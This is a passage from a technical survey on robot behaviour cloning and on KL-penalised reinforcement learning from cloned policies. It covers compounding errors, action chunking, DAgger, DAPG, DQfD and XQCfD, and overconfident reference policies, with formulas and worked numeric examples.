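where C is a constant and the cap c depends on how sharply the policy may change its action from one state to the next. More demonstrations reduce ε_N but not the factor in front of it, which is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. In a simulation of such a system, random commands did better than every learned policy, because they did not interfere with the system's tendency to settle.

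The theorem covers policies that choose one action at a time from the current state, either without randomness or with the same random spread in every state. If deviations grow on their own, the factor can be 2^H for any method that learns from demonstrations alone. These are worst cases, and the factor may be much smaller in typical robot tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path.

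Many robot policies predict a *chunk* of several actions and carry out the whole chunk before the next observation. Park and Levine's simulated arm takes 50 commands per second, so a chunk of 25 lasts half a second. On two tasks, policies with such chunks worked, while policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with unlimited data.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, give one explanation of why executing actions in chunks helps. While a chunk runs, the policy cannot react wrongly to its own deviation, and in a system that settles by itself the deviation shrinks. They prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent the deviation from growing exponentially in such systems. Many robot arms are like this, because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards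 each commanded position. The proof does not cover a robot that has to keep its balance, and no robot can respond to a slipping block during a chunk.

Park and Levine found signs of a second cause. A person approaching a block has usually decided which side to grasp, but a single image may not show that decision. A policy that chooses again 50 times per second can waver between sides. When the scripted demonstrator replanned at every step, so that its actions did not depend on an earlier decision, the advantage of chunks shrank but did not disappear.

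### Learning the wrong cue

ALVINN learned to steer by a roadside ditch, a cue that worked in its training data but not elsewhere. Such coincidences are common in small datasets. Suppose a robot arm should approach a block from the left or the right depending on which way the block points, and the images also contain 100 irrelevant two-way features that stay fixed during a run, such as whether a lamp is on. If each feature is equally likely to take either value, the probability that it matches the block's direction perfectly across five runs is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 1/16. About six of the 100 features would then predict the approach as well as the block does. With twenty runs, the expected number of such features is 0.0002. Testing on held-out moments from the same five runs would not reveal the problem, because the same coincidences hold there.

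Other misleading cues do not go away with more data. Park and Levine gave their policy the previous 24 states as well as the current one, which lowered its prediction error but could also lower its success rate, even with unlimited demonstrations. The policy may have learned to repeat its last action. At 50 commands per second, the next action is almost the same as the last, so repeating it gives a low prediction error, but the policy then tends to keep doing whatever it is already doing. Park and Levine do not consider the question settled.

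### Remedies that need no task reward

A simple remedy is to add noisy copies of the recorded states. Liu, You and colleagues (2026) do this in *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, where they clone a planning program's movements as a starting point for training walking robots. Each copy keeps the original action, on the assumption that it is still right in nearby states. This makes the policy less sensitive to small deviations but, unlike ALVINN's shifted images, gives it no examples of how to correct them. Liu and colleagues also note that if the noisy copies share one camera image, the network can rely on the image and ignore the altered joint positions. They blank out the images in part of the training data to make this less likely.

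Zhang and colleagues instead add random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so the demonstrations include how it gets back on course. This assumes that the expert can recover from the noise and that the noise does no harm in that setting. The method substantially improved cloning on Half Cheetah.

*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, comes from the paper by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell that gave the uHε bound. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner trains on the old and new examples together. Repeating this gives the learner corrections for its own mistakes. But the expert has to remain available, and a poor policy has to be allowed to act. People also find it awkward to give the right command when they are not in control. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Half Cheetah, adding noise did about as well as repeated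 methods like DAgger. On a simulated humanoid, the repeated methods could do worse, partly because the early policies performed so badly.

Ford and colleagues need no further help from the expert, but their learner has to practise in the environment. They clone several policies from the same demonstrations and use reinforcement learning to steer the learner towards states where these policies agree, assuming that such states resemble those in the demonstrations. From one demonstration, this raised the score from 708 to 1,690 on Half Cheetah and from 704 to 1,140 on Hopper, closing about half the gap to training with the true reward. An earlier version only penalised disagreement, and on a pole-balancing task the learner quickly ended its episodes to avoid further penalties. Subtracting a running average from the penalty reduced this incentive.

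Retrieval policies keep the demonstrations and consult them while acting. One such policy, DARP, finds the recorded states most similar to the current one. For each recorded state, a network receives that state, the action taken there and the difference from the current state, and outputs an action. DARP then averages these actions. The network learns how actions should change with small differences between states, and these differences can resemble those in the training data even when the current state does not. In Pfeifer and colleagues' experiments, DARP raised success from 47% to 72% at stacking cubes and from 44% to 92% at assembling a real table. It depends on a good measure of similarity, and it did worse than ordinary cloning when it retrieved too few states.

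BPC looks for a weighted mixture of stored stretches of behaviour that reproduces the last few moments, applies the same weights to the actions that followed each stretch, and adds a small learned correction. Both of its failed drone flights happened because different parts of the figure of eight look alike. Adang and colleagues acknowledge that the stored recordings may not contain the recovery actions a robot needs far from the demonstrated states.

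The remaining remedy is to start from a large model pretrained on other data. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes vision-language-action models, which link knowledge from images and text to robot commands. Fine-tuning one on a few demonstrations relies on this knowledge carrying over to the new task. It may carry over only in part because, as the survey notes, being able to recognise a new cup does not mean a robot can grip it.

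Adang and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, π0.5, for 20 hours per task on the same demonstrations that BPC processed in at most two minutes. The pretrained model placed a bag of coffee beans correctly in 39 of 40 trials, against 36 for BPC, and put a sponge in a drawer in all 40, against 38. On a third task, moving the bag from one of two plates to the other, it succeeded only 8 times, against 34 for BPC. The pretrained model's input covers only the current moment, so once the bag is in the air, nothing in the input shows which plate it came from.

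## How does a penalty for leaving the cloned policy change reinforcement learning?

Unlike the remedies described so far, reinforcement learning gives the learner a measure of success, which it can use to correct the cloned policy's mistakes. The penalty, λ times the KL divergence from the cloned policy, limits how far these corrections go.

### The best policy for a single decision

Suppose the learner makes only one choice, and action a earns the reward r(a). The penalised objective is then

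$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

and the policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^{*}(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,e^{r(b)/\lambda}$$

The formula multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r(a)/λ), and dividing by Z makes the results add up to 1. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives a two-line proof. Solving the formula for log π_ref(a) and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into

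$$\lambda \log Z \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

In the earlier example, the demonstrator always chose the first of four actions, and the add-one rule gave reference probabilities of 4/7, 1/7, 1/7 and 1/7. Suppose that only the second action earns a reward, of 1. With λ = 1, the formula multiplies the second action's probability by e, or 2.72, so the four probabilities are in the ratio 4 : 2.72 : 1 : 1. The learner takes the second action 31% of the time, up from 14% under the reference policy. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 7.39 and the learner takes the second action 55% of the time, but it still takes the demonstrator's action 30% of the time, although that action earns nothing. Raising the second action's probability to 90% requires a λ of about 0.25.

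If the reference policy gives an action probability zero, the learner never takes it, whatever its reward. Very small probabilities are nearly as bad. If the reference policy takes an action once in a million times, the learner takes it half the time only if its reward exceeds that of the others by 13.8 λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. When the reward for success is 1, this requires a λ below 0.07.

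### Tasks with many steps

In a longer task the same formula applies at every step, with the reward r(a) replaced by a value Q that also counts what happens later. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* gives the equations:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{h+1}(s')\big], \qquad V_h(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref},h}(a \mid s)\,e^{Q_h(s,a)/\lambda}$$

V is the most that the learner can get from a state after subtracting penalties. The calculation starts at the last step, where nothing follows, and works backwards. In the example with four actions, V is 0.22 for λ = 1 and 0.32 for λ = 0.5. It approaches the reference policy's average reward, 0.14, as λ grows, and the best action's reward, 1, as λ nears zero.

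Small departures from the reference policy add up over an episode. If each action always has the same effect, the best penalised policy produces each episode with a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(R/λ), where R is the episode's total reward and λ is the penalty weight. Suppose the arm succeeds only if it moves left at ten particular steps, and the cloned policy moves left at each of them with probability 1/4. The cloned policy then succeeds about once in a million episodes. The best penalised policy succeeds 2% of the time with λ = 0.1, and halving λ to 0.05 raises this to 99.8%.

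### What each order of the divergence punishes

The formula above applies when the learner's policy comes first in the divergence. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) calls this order the reverse KL divergence and notes that it is popular. It penalizes the learner for taking actions that the reference policy rarely takes, but only slightly for dropping one of several actions that the reference policy uses. Putting the reference policy first instead penalizes the learner for neglecting actions that the reference policy takes, while letting it try new ones as long as it keeps some probability on the old ones.

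The difference is largest when the reference policy comes from plain counting and gives the probabilities (1, 0, 0, 0). Only the second action earns a reward. With the learner first, the learner can never take that action. With the reference policy first, the learner maximises p + λ log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the second action, and the best choice is p = 1 − λ for any λ up to 1. The table gives the learner's probability of taking the second action for both reference policies.

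| λ | Add-one reference, learner first | Add-one reference, reference first | Plain counting, learner first | Plain counting, reference first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 62% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 92% | 0% | 90% |

The bottom row shows the drawback of putting the reference policy first. As λ falls, the probability of the useless actions shrinks only in proportion to λ, rather than exponentially as it does with the learner first. Even after finding the right action, the learner therefore keeps taking the wrong ones fairly often, which matters in a task with 100 steps.

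### A bound on the final loss

The penalty makes the learner maximise something other than reward, so one needs to know how much reward this can cost. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* answers with a short proof. Let ε_E be the demonstrator's own loss compared with the best possible policy. Let ε_RL be the optimisation error, the amount by which the trained policy π^RL falls short of the best possible penalised objective. Three facts are enough:

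$$V^{\pi^{\mathrm{E}}} = J_\lambda(\pi^{\mathrm{E}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi^{\mathrm{E}}\|\pi^{\mathrm{BC}}), \qquad J_\lambda(\pi^{\mathrm{E}}) \le J_\lambda(\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}) + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}, \qquad J_\lambda(\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}) \le V^{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}}$$

The equation is the definition of the penalised objective, applied to the demonstrator. The first inequality holds because the demonstrator's policy is one of those the learner could have chosen, and the second because a penalty is never negative. Chaining them and adding the demonstrator's own loss gives

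$$V^{*} - V^{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\mathrm{E}} + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi^{\mathrm{E}} \,\|\, \pi^{\mathrm{BC}})$$

The divergence in the bound has the demonstrator as its first argument, while the penalty has the learner, because the last term is the penalty the demonstrator would incur in the learner's place. The proof does not depend on π^BC having come from cloning, so the bound holds for any reference policy close to a good demonstrator. The bound also does not limit the learner to the demonstrator's level. A poor demonstrator weakens the guarantee, but the learner may still do much better than it.

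The last term explains why the best λ grows with the number of demonstrations. A clone that is closer to the demonstrator penalises the demonstrator's behaviour less, so λ can be larger for the same loss of success. In a 100-step task with four actions and a perfectly consistent demonstrator, the divergence is 0.56 per step, or 56 per episode, if the add-one clone has seen every state three times. If success earns 1 and the penalty may lower the success rate by at most five percentage points, λ cannot exceed 0.0009. With 100 observations of every state, the divergence falls to 2.9 per episode, and λ can be as large as 0.017.

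### How much experience the demonstrations save

A larger λ makes the penalised problem easier to learn, although setting λ close to zero would remove the last term of the bound. Suppose two actions are equally likely under the reference policy and one is better by 0.1, but the learner has so little data that it estimates the other is better by 0.1. Without a penalty, it always takes the worse action and loses 0.1. With λ = 1, the best penalised policy takes the better action 52.5% of the time and the learner takes it 47.5% of the time, so the learner loses only 0.005 in the penalised objective. If the true and estimated differences are both halved, the loss without a penalty halves to 0.05, while the loss with the penalty falls to a quarter, 0.00125.

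Errors in estimated values shrink with the square root of the amount of experience. To halve its loss, a learner without a penalty therefore needs four times as much experience, while a penalised learner needs about twice as much. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* presents an algorithm that achieves this. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of each action's value, and in most episodes it picks one random step at which to try the action with the widest gap between them. To come within ε of the best penalised objective, it needs a number of episodes of order

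$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\lambda\,\varepsilon}$$

The divergence from the demonstrator to the clone is at most of order SAH/N, so one can set λ to about Nε/(SAH) before the last term of the bound exceeds ε. Substituting this λ gives

$$\frac{H^6S^3A^2}{N\,\varepsilon^2}$$

so twice as many demonstrations halve the experience needed. This is the paper's main result, and its introduction presents it as a significant improvement on learning without demonstrations.

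For a handful of demonstrations, however, the bound is much worse than the one for ignoring them. Good algorithms without demonstrations need of order SAH³/ε² episodes. The new bound is smaller only if

$$N > H^3S^2A$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. With 100 steps, 50 states and four actions, this is ten billion demonstrations. With so many, the same paper's bound for cloning alone is of order SAH²/N = 1/(SH) for a consistent demonstrator. That is a loss of 0.0002 out of a possible 100, which leaves reinforcement learning almost nothing to improve. A demonstrator who acts partly at random is a better case for the method, since the bound on cloning alone is then about 0.14. None of this means that demonstrations do harm, because both formulas are upper bounds and the powers of H and S in the new one may be an artefact of the proof.

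Liu's result suggests how much a better proof could gain. It concerns a learner that can test any action in any state at will, and a discounted task in which H stands for the effective number of steps. For this case Liu proves that the experience needed is of order

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,\lambda\}}$$

and that no algorithm can do better over a wide range of ε, up to logarithmic factors. A penalty speeds up learning under this formula only if λ is larger than ε. Nobody has proved the same rate for a learner that has to find its own way through the task. If it did hold there, setting λ to Nε/(SAH) would require more than SAH demonstrations, or 20,000 in the example.

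λ can exceed ε only if the divergence from the demonstrator to the clone totals less than 1 over a whole episode. In a 100-step task, the add-one clone of a consistent demonstrator meets this condition after about 300 observations of every state.

Liu's rate is the same for every reference policy, good or bad, and it assumes that the learner can start from any state. It therefore leaves out an important practical benefit of demonstrations, which is that a cloned policy gives exploration a head start.

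### Starting points, imitation losses and stored demonstrations

Engineers used demonstrations to get this benefit long before anyone analysed the penalty. The simplest way is to start reinforcement learning from the cloned policy without a penalty, though nothing then keeps the policy close to the clone if training makes it worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose designers trained a network on expert moves and used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning.

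DAPG, the method for robotic hands, adds such a pull. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022), which uses DAPG for its own experiments, writes the direction of each update as

$$g = \sum_{\text{own steps}} A(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) \;+\; \sum_{\text{recorded steps}} w(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The first sum runs over the learner's own experience. A is the *advantage*, the amount by which an action turned out better than the policy's average in that state, so this sum makes good actions more likely. The second sum runs over the demonstrations and makes the recorded actions more likely, as cloning does. Its weight w shrinks exponentially to zero during training. If w shrank by 5% per round, for example, less than 1% would remain after 100 rounds.

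The second sum resembles a penalty with the reference policy as its first argument, because it penalises the learner for giving low probability to the demonstrator's actions. However, it applies only in recorded states.

DAPG used 25 demonstrations per task to train a simulated five-fingered hand, with 24 joints to control, to move a ball, open a door, hammer a nail and turn a pen. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* found that ordinary reinforcement learning could solve these tasks only after researchers added many hand-designed rewards for partial progress, and that the resulting movements were unnatural and fragile. With the demonstrations, DAPG needed up to 30 times less experience than ordinary reinforcement learning with those rewards, and less than five hours of training per task. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement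 Learning* (2018), a follow-up by the same group, used the method on real robot hands.

The results depended on where the ball started. In a pilot study with the original demonstrations, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* trained DAPG for 100 rounds with the ball starting in a region 30 centimetres wide. The hand succeeded more than 95% of the time in that region, but only 69% when the region was widened to 50 centimetres. Reinforcement learning had improved the policy only for the starting positions used in training.

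Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) stores the demonstrations instead of cloning a separate policy. It builds on DQN, which learns the value Q of every action and takes the action with the highest value. DQN keeps its experience in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly trains on samples from it. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) explains that DQfD keeps the demonstrations in this buffer permanently and samples them more often than their number alone would imply.

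Ordinary Q-learning on the demonstrations would not be enough, because they contain no information about actions the demonstrator never took. The network may give such an action a high value by accident. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), which introduced DQfD, therefore adds a margin loss for each recorded action a_E:

$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here ℓ is zero for the recorded action and a fixed margin for all others. Suppose the demonstrator lowered the gripper, the network values lowering at 0.5 and raising at 0.7, and the margin is 0.1. The loss is then 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3, and it reaches zero only when the network values lowering at least 0.1 higher than any other action. The paper calls this loss critical for training on the demonstrations to have any effect before practice begins. On Atari games, DQfD started with better scores than DQN and learned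 faster.

DQfD still applies the margin loss to the demonstrations while the learner practises, so in recorded states the loss favours the demonstrator's action even after the learner has found a better one. Q-learning on the recordings also needs the reward at every recorded step, whereas cloning does not need rewards.

### How early training erases the cloned policy

Many current algorithms combine a policy, called the *actor*, with a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the value Q of each action. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with high estimated values. Cloning produces an actor but no critic, so engineers often initialise the critic with random weights.

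In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) explain why this can destroy the cloned policy. The cloned policy is good for the real task but does not maximise a random critic's estimates, so training quickly replaces it with one that does. Suppose the reference policy lowers the gripper with probability 5/8 and moves left with probability 2/8, and a random critic gives moving left a value 0.2 higher. With λ = 1, the one-step formula still makes lowering about twice as likely as moving left. If λ is below 0.22, moving left becomes more likely, and with λ = 0.01 the arm practically always moves left. The best penalised policy always scores at least as well as the reference policy on the critic's estimates, but not necessarily on the real task.

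If the only reward comes at the end of the task, the damage can be permanent. Once the arm stops reaching for the block, its new experience contains no rewards that could correct the critic's error.

Palenicek and colleagues tested their remedy on 11 simulated manipulation tasks that reward only success, most of them with 200 demonstrations. Their method, XQCfD, starts from the cloned policy, trains the critic on the demonstrations before practice begins, and penalises divergence from the clone. Half of every training batch comes from the demonstrations. They compared it with simpler uses of the same demonstrations, built on the same underlying algorithm:

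- The variant that only started from the cloned policy consistently failed once training had erased that policy.
- Variants that kept the demonstrations in the replay buffer could recover. But where cloning had worked well, they often needed between 100,000 and a million steps of practice to get back to its level.
- XQCfD lost little or nothing at the start of practice. On a task of picking up a can, the strongest alternatives needed about a million more steps to catch up.

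XQCfD's advantage depended on the quality of the clone. On two tasks where the clone succeeded only 20–30% of the time, XQCfD was barely better than keeping the demonstrations in the buffer. XQCfD was the only method to succeed at all at stacking three cubes, but it improved on cloning by only 10% there, even with 1,000 demonstrations.

To test what the penalty contributes, Palenicek and colleagues replaced it with the usual bonus for random actions. In six of the 11 tasks, the policy then lost what it had learned and never recovered. In the other five, the clone had been weak to begin with. The researchers could not explain why the learner failed to recover even though it still had the demonstrations. The test may overstate the penalty's importance, because the bonus pushes the policy towards random behaviour, which removing the penalty alone would not do.

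Other recent systems also protect the clone from an untrained critic. *HuMBLE* (2026) trains robots to walk in a human-like way, and warns that a random critic quickly degrades the style learned from people. It therefore begins with a *warm-up* that trains only the critic and keeps the policy fixed. The warm-up starts with a critic from an earlier training stage, which already approximates the values of a similar policy. Another approach, WSRL, collects some episodes with the original policy before any updates begin. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) describes WSRL as a way to stabilise learners that no longer have their original data, since deleting those data can make a learner rapidly lose its skills.

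Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, combine a warm-up with a penalty to train a policy that draws the copper connections on circuit boards. They also separate the critic from the layers it would otherwise share with the policy, so that training the critic cannot alter those layers. On real test boards, cloning followed by penalised reinforcement learning completed 67.2% without a rule violation, compared with 38.0% for reinforcement learning alone. This comparison tests the whole procedure rather than the penalty alone, and the policy learned from 100,000 computer-generated demonstrations, so it provides little evidence about learning from a handful.

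Fine-tuning can move a policy away from the demonstrations even when the critic is good. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, trained policies to decide which of 51 power plants should run in each of 72 hours. Policies trained from scratch kept about twice as many plants running as the best schedule. The learner explores by switching plants on and off at random, and spare plants protect against its own random shutdowns. A policy cloned from optimal schedules began with few spare plants but drifted towards running more under standard fine-tuning. More conservative fine-tuning prevented the drift and brought costs within 2.6% of the optimum. The drifting policy was adapting correctly to its training conditions, but these differed from the conditions in which people would use it.

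### Choosing λ and changing it during training

A strong penalty reduces the drop in performance when reinforcement learning begins, but it also limits later improvement. Palenicek and colleagues saw both effects on three tasks when they compared penalty strengths of λ = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They also tried fewer demonstrations, as few as five on the robot-hand tasks. Consistent with the theory, this could produce a weaker clone and weaker results after reinforcement learning. They suggest adjusting the penalty to the quality of the clone.

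Some systems do better without any penalty. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), on robot navigation, reports that removing it improved results, probably because the policy could then adapt to obstacle layouts that were rare in its original training data. Two other safeguards remained. Part of the network was frozen, and *clipping* removed the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. Clipping compares the policy with its own previous version rather than with the clone, so it slows the policy's movement away from the clone without limiting how far it eventually moves. At 20% per update, for example, an action's probability could grow about sixfold in ten updates.

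One compromise is to start with a large λ, while the critic is unreliable, and reduce it as the critic improves. In the example with four actions, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 would raise the probability of the rewarded action from 31% to 99.97%. By the bound on the final loss, a smaller λ at the end also reduces how much reward the learner can lose because the clone is imperfect, provided the learner has had enough experience to keep its optimisation error low.

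DAPG's shrinking imitation weight is an early version of this idea, but it shrinks on a fixed schedule, whether or not the critic has become reliable. Recent systems often keep the weight constant. Song and colleagues use 0.05 in their main experiments. Palenicek and colleagues found that a fixed weight was enough to prevent the loss of cloned behaviour, but they list it as a limitation and leave schedules that adapt λ during training to future work.

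## Why can the penalty mislead the learner in unfamiliar states?

The penalty compares the learner with the cloned policy in every state the learner reaches, including states that no demonstration covers. In those states, the cloned policy should ideally spread its probability widely, so that the penalty is weak and the learner can follow the reward. But Rudner and colleagues found that neural networks fitted by maximum likelihood tend to become more certain away from the demonstrations. The penalty is then strongest where the cloned policy has the least data.

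### How a cloned policy becomes overconfident

For continuous commands, the network usually outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve. Leaving out a constant, maximum likelihood minimises the following quantity for each recorded action a:

$$\log \sigma(s) + \frac{(a-\mu(s))^2}{2\,\sigma(s)^2}$$

The best σ equals the typical prediction error. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1. If the network misses the recorded commands by about 0.1, the best σ is 0.1, and if further training reduces the error to 0.01, the best σ falls to 0.01. Such a small σ is reasonable in the recorded states, but the same network weights also determine σ in all other states, where no training example would push it back up.

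Rudner and colleagues plotted the variance, σ², of a policy cloned from demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door. The variance was small along the demonstrations and nearly zero away from them. Over five training runs, the variance away from the demonstrations kept falling as training went on. They attributed this to the training objective, which encourages the network to use its capacity on the demonstrated states.

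That explains why σ is arbitrary in other states, but not why it would be low. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, describe the behaviour of such networks away from the data as undefined, and say the commands typically end up at the limits of the permitted range. Overconfidence in unfamiliar states may therefore be common but not inevitable.

### How overconfidence strengthens the penalty

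If the learner's policy is also a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the reference policy is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})^2}{2\,\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The important term in the penalty is the squared difference between the means, divided by twice the reference variance. If the means differ by 0.5, this term is 0.5 when σ_ref is 0.5 and 50 when σ_ref is 0.05.

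Suppose the gripper has drifted off course in the block task. The reference policy's mean command is 0, but the right correction is 0.5, and the value of a command a is −(a − 0.5)². With λ = 0.1 and σ_ref = 0.5, the best penalised policy has a mean of 0.42, which is most of the correction. With σ_ref = 0.05, its mean is only 0.02, so the gripper hardly corrects.

Rudner and colleagues state the problem in terms of gradients, the slopes that training follows. Let φ be the learner's parameters, and let the function f_φ turn random noise ε into a command a. Their Proposition 1 gives the gradient of the learner's loss:

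$$\Big(\lambda\nabla_a \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s) - \lambda\nabla_a \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) - \nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big)\nabla_\phi f_\phi(\varepsilon; s) + \lambda\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)$$

For a Gaussian reference policy, the second term in the large brackets contains

$$-\nabla_a \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) = \frac{a-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)}{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)^2}$$

If the gap between a and the reference mean stays fixed, this term grows without limit as σ_ref approaches zero. So does the whole gradient, unless the command does not depend on φ. Halving σ_ref quadruples the term. In the example, when the learner tries the right command, 0.5, the penalty pulls it back towards 0 with strength 0.2 if σ_ref is 0.5, and with strength 20 if σ_ref is 0.05. The slope of the value never exceeds 1 between the two commands.

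The optimizer can't fully fix this. Rudner and colleagues train with Adam, which rescales gradients so that a large gradient doesn't cause an equally large step. But Adam rescales the combined gradient of the penalty and the value, so the penalty still outweighs the value.

The penalty also distorts the critic, because the value of a state includes the penalties the learner receives there and later. In the example with σ_ref = 0.05, making the full correction incurs a penalty of about 5, while putting the block into the bowl gives a reward of 1. The learner can avoid this penalty by copying the reference policy's bad command or by staying away from unfamiliar states, but it doesn't learn to recover in either case.

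### Testing the effect of the variance

In one experiment, Rudner and colleagues took a reference policy whose mean commands reached 60% of optimal performance and gave it the same variance in every state, trying 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 on simulated walking and running robots. Lower variances produced larger penalties and gradients, and training became unstable or reached lower scores. Still smaller variances made the gradients too large for the computer to represent.

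This experiment is weak evidence about unfamiliar states in particular, because a constant variance applies in familiar states too. In the part of the penalty that contains the means, dividing the variance by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. The experiment may therefore show only that a penalty can be too strong.

A more informative experiment, on the door-opening task, compared reference policies that had the same mean commands and differed only in how their variance depended on the state. The mean commands succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. When the variance came from neural networks, including two methods designed to improve their uncertainty estimates, the learner succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse. When it came from a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, the learner succeeded nearly every time. A penalty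 for departing from a fairly good policy can therefore make the learner perform far worse than that policy, although this result comes from a single task.

### The Gaussian-process reference policy

A Gaussian process predicts the command in a new state by comparing that state with all the recorded ones. A function k, the *kernel*, measures how similar two states are. A common choice is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the states and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. Let S be the recorded states, A the recorded commands, and K the table of similarities between every pair of recorded states. If the average command before seeing any data is 0, the prediction is

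$$\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s) = k(s,S)\,K^{-1}A, \qquad \sigma^2_{\mathrm{ref}}(s) = k(s,s) - k(s,S)\,K^{-1}k(S,s)$$

Without data, the variance is k(s,s), and the recordings reduce it only in states that resemble them. With a single recorded state and a starting variance of 1, the variance is 1 − k². It is zero at the recorded state, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at a distance of 2ℓ. At 2ℓ, a difference of 0.5 between the means adds only 0.13 to the divergence, compared with 50 for the overconfident network. The mean command also returns to 0, so the policy does not extrapolate to extreme commands.

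Rudner and colleagues built this reference policy into an algorithm named N-PPAC. They tested it on three simulated robots, one with four legs and two with two legs, using 15 demonstrations from a trained program, each 1,000 steps long. They also tested it on the simulated hand, which had to open a door or turn a pen and was rewarded only for success. Those tests used 25 demonstrations of 200 steps each.

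BRAC is the closest comparison, since it uses the same actor-critic algorithm as N-PPAC but penalises divergence from a neural-network clone. ABM fits its reference policy by giving more weight to recorded actions that seem good for the current task. AWAC has no explicit reference policy and stays near the demonstrations by training on stored data. N-PPAC outperformed all the baselines on the three walking and running tasks, where BRAC and ABM levelled off at lower scores, and it matched or beat them on the hand tasks. It opened the door 90% of the time after 100,000 steps of practice, while AWAC needed four times as much practice and most of the other methods learned nothing useful.

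On Half Cheetah, N-PPAC did as well with one demonstration as with 15, but the robot starts every episode in nearly the same position. In the block task, one recording misses nine starting positions, and at those the Gaussian process would mostly just make the penalty weak.

The price is computation. Fitting a Gaussian process exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of recorded steps, so 15 demonstrations need 3,375 times as much work as one. This happens before practice begins. During practice, the cost of each comparison with the reference policy grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. Rudner and colleagues measured the time for one round of training, which involves 1,000 batches of such comparisons:

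| Recorded steps | Half Cheetah, network | Half Cheetah, Gaussian process | Door, network | Door, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.0 s | 16.1 s | 19.6 s | 23.8 s |
| 5,000 | 11.6 s | 18.3 s | 19.6 s | 33.6 s |
| 15,000 | 12.0 s | 46.5 s | not reported | not reported |

Training takes about a third longer with one demonstration and nearly four times as long with 15, so using only a handful adds less training time.

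Camera images are a harder problem than computing time because the kernel needs a sensible measure of distance between states. In the door task, a state is a list of 39 numbers, such as joint positions. With images, a slight camera movement can change almost every pixel even though the scene is the same. Rudner and colleagues leave suitable models for images to future research.

### Simpler remedies

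The most obvious fix is a *variance floor*, a minimum value for σ². Rudner and colleagues object that a floor prevents the divergence from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the learner towards bad commands because the variance does not grow in unfamiliar states. Their neural-network reference policies already had a floor of about 0.01 and still failed on the door task. In the gripper example, a variance of 0.01 lets the learner make only 17% of the correction. A higher floor would allow more of the correction, but would also weaken the penalty in familiar states, where the demonstrations are a good guide.

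*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) provides later evidence that a floor helps with numerical stability. It fine-tunes diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a command in many small steps. Each step has a Gaussian distribution, and the paper sets a minimum standard deviation of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01) when calculating probabilities, because this makes training more stable. However, its main training objective has no penalty for leaving the clone, so a bad reference command can't hold the learner back in the same way.

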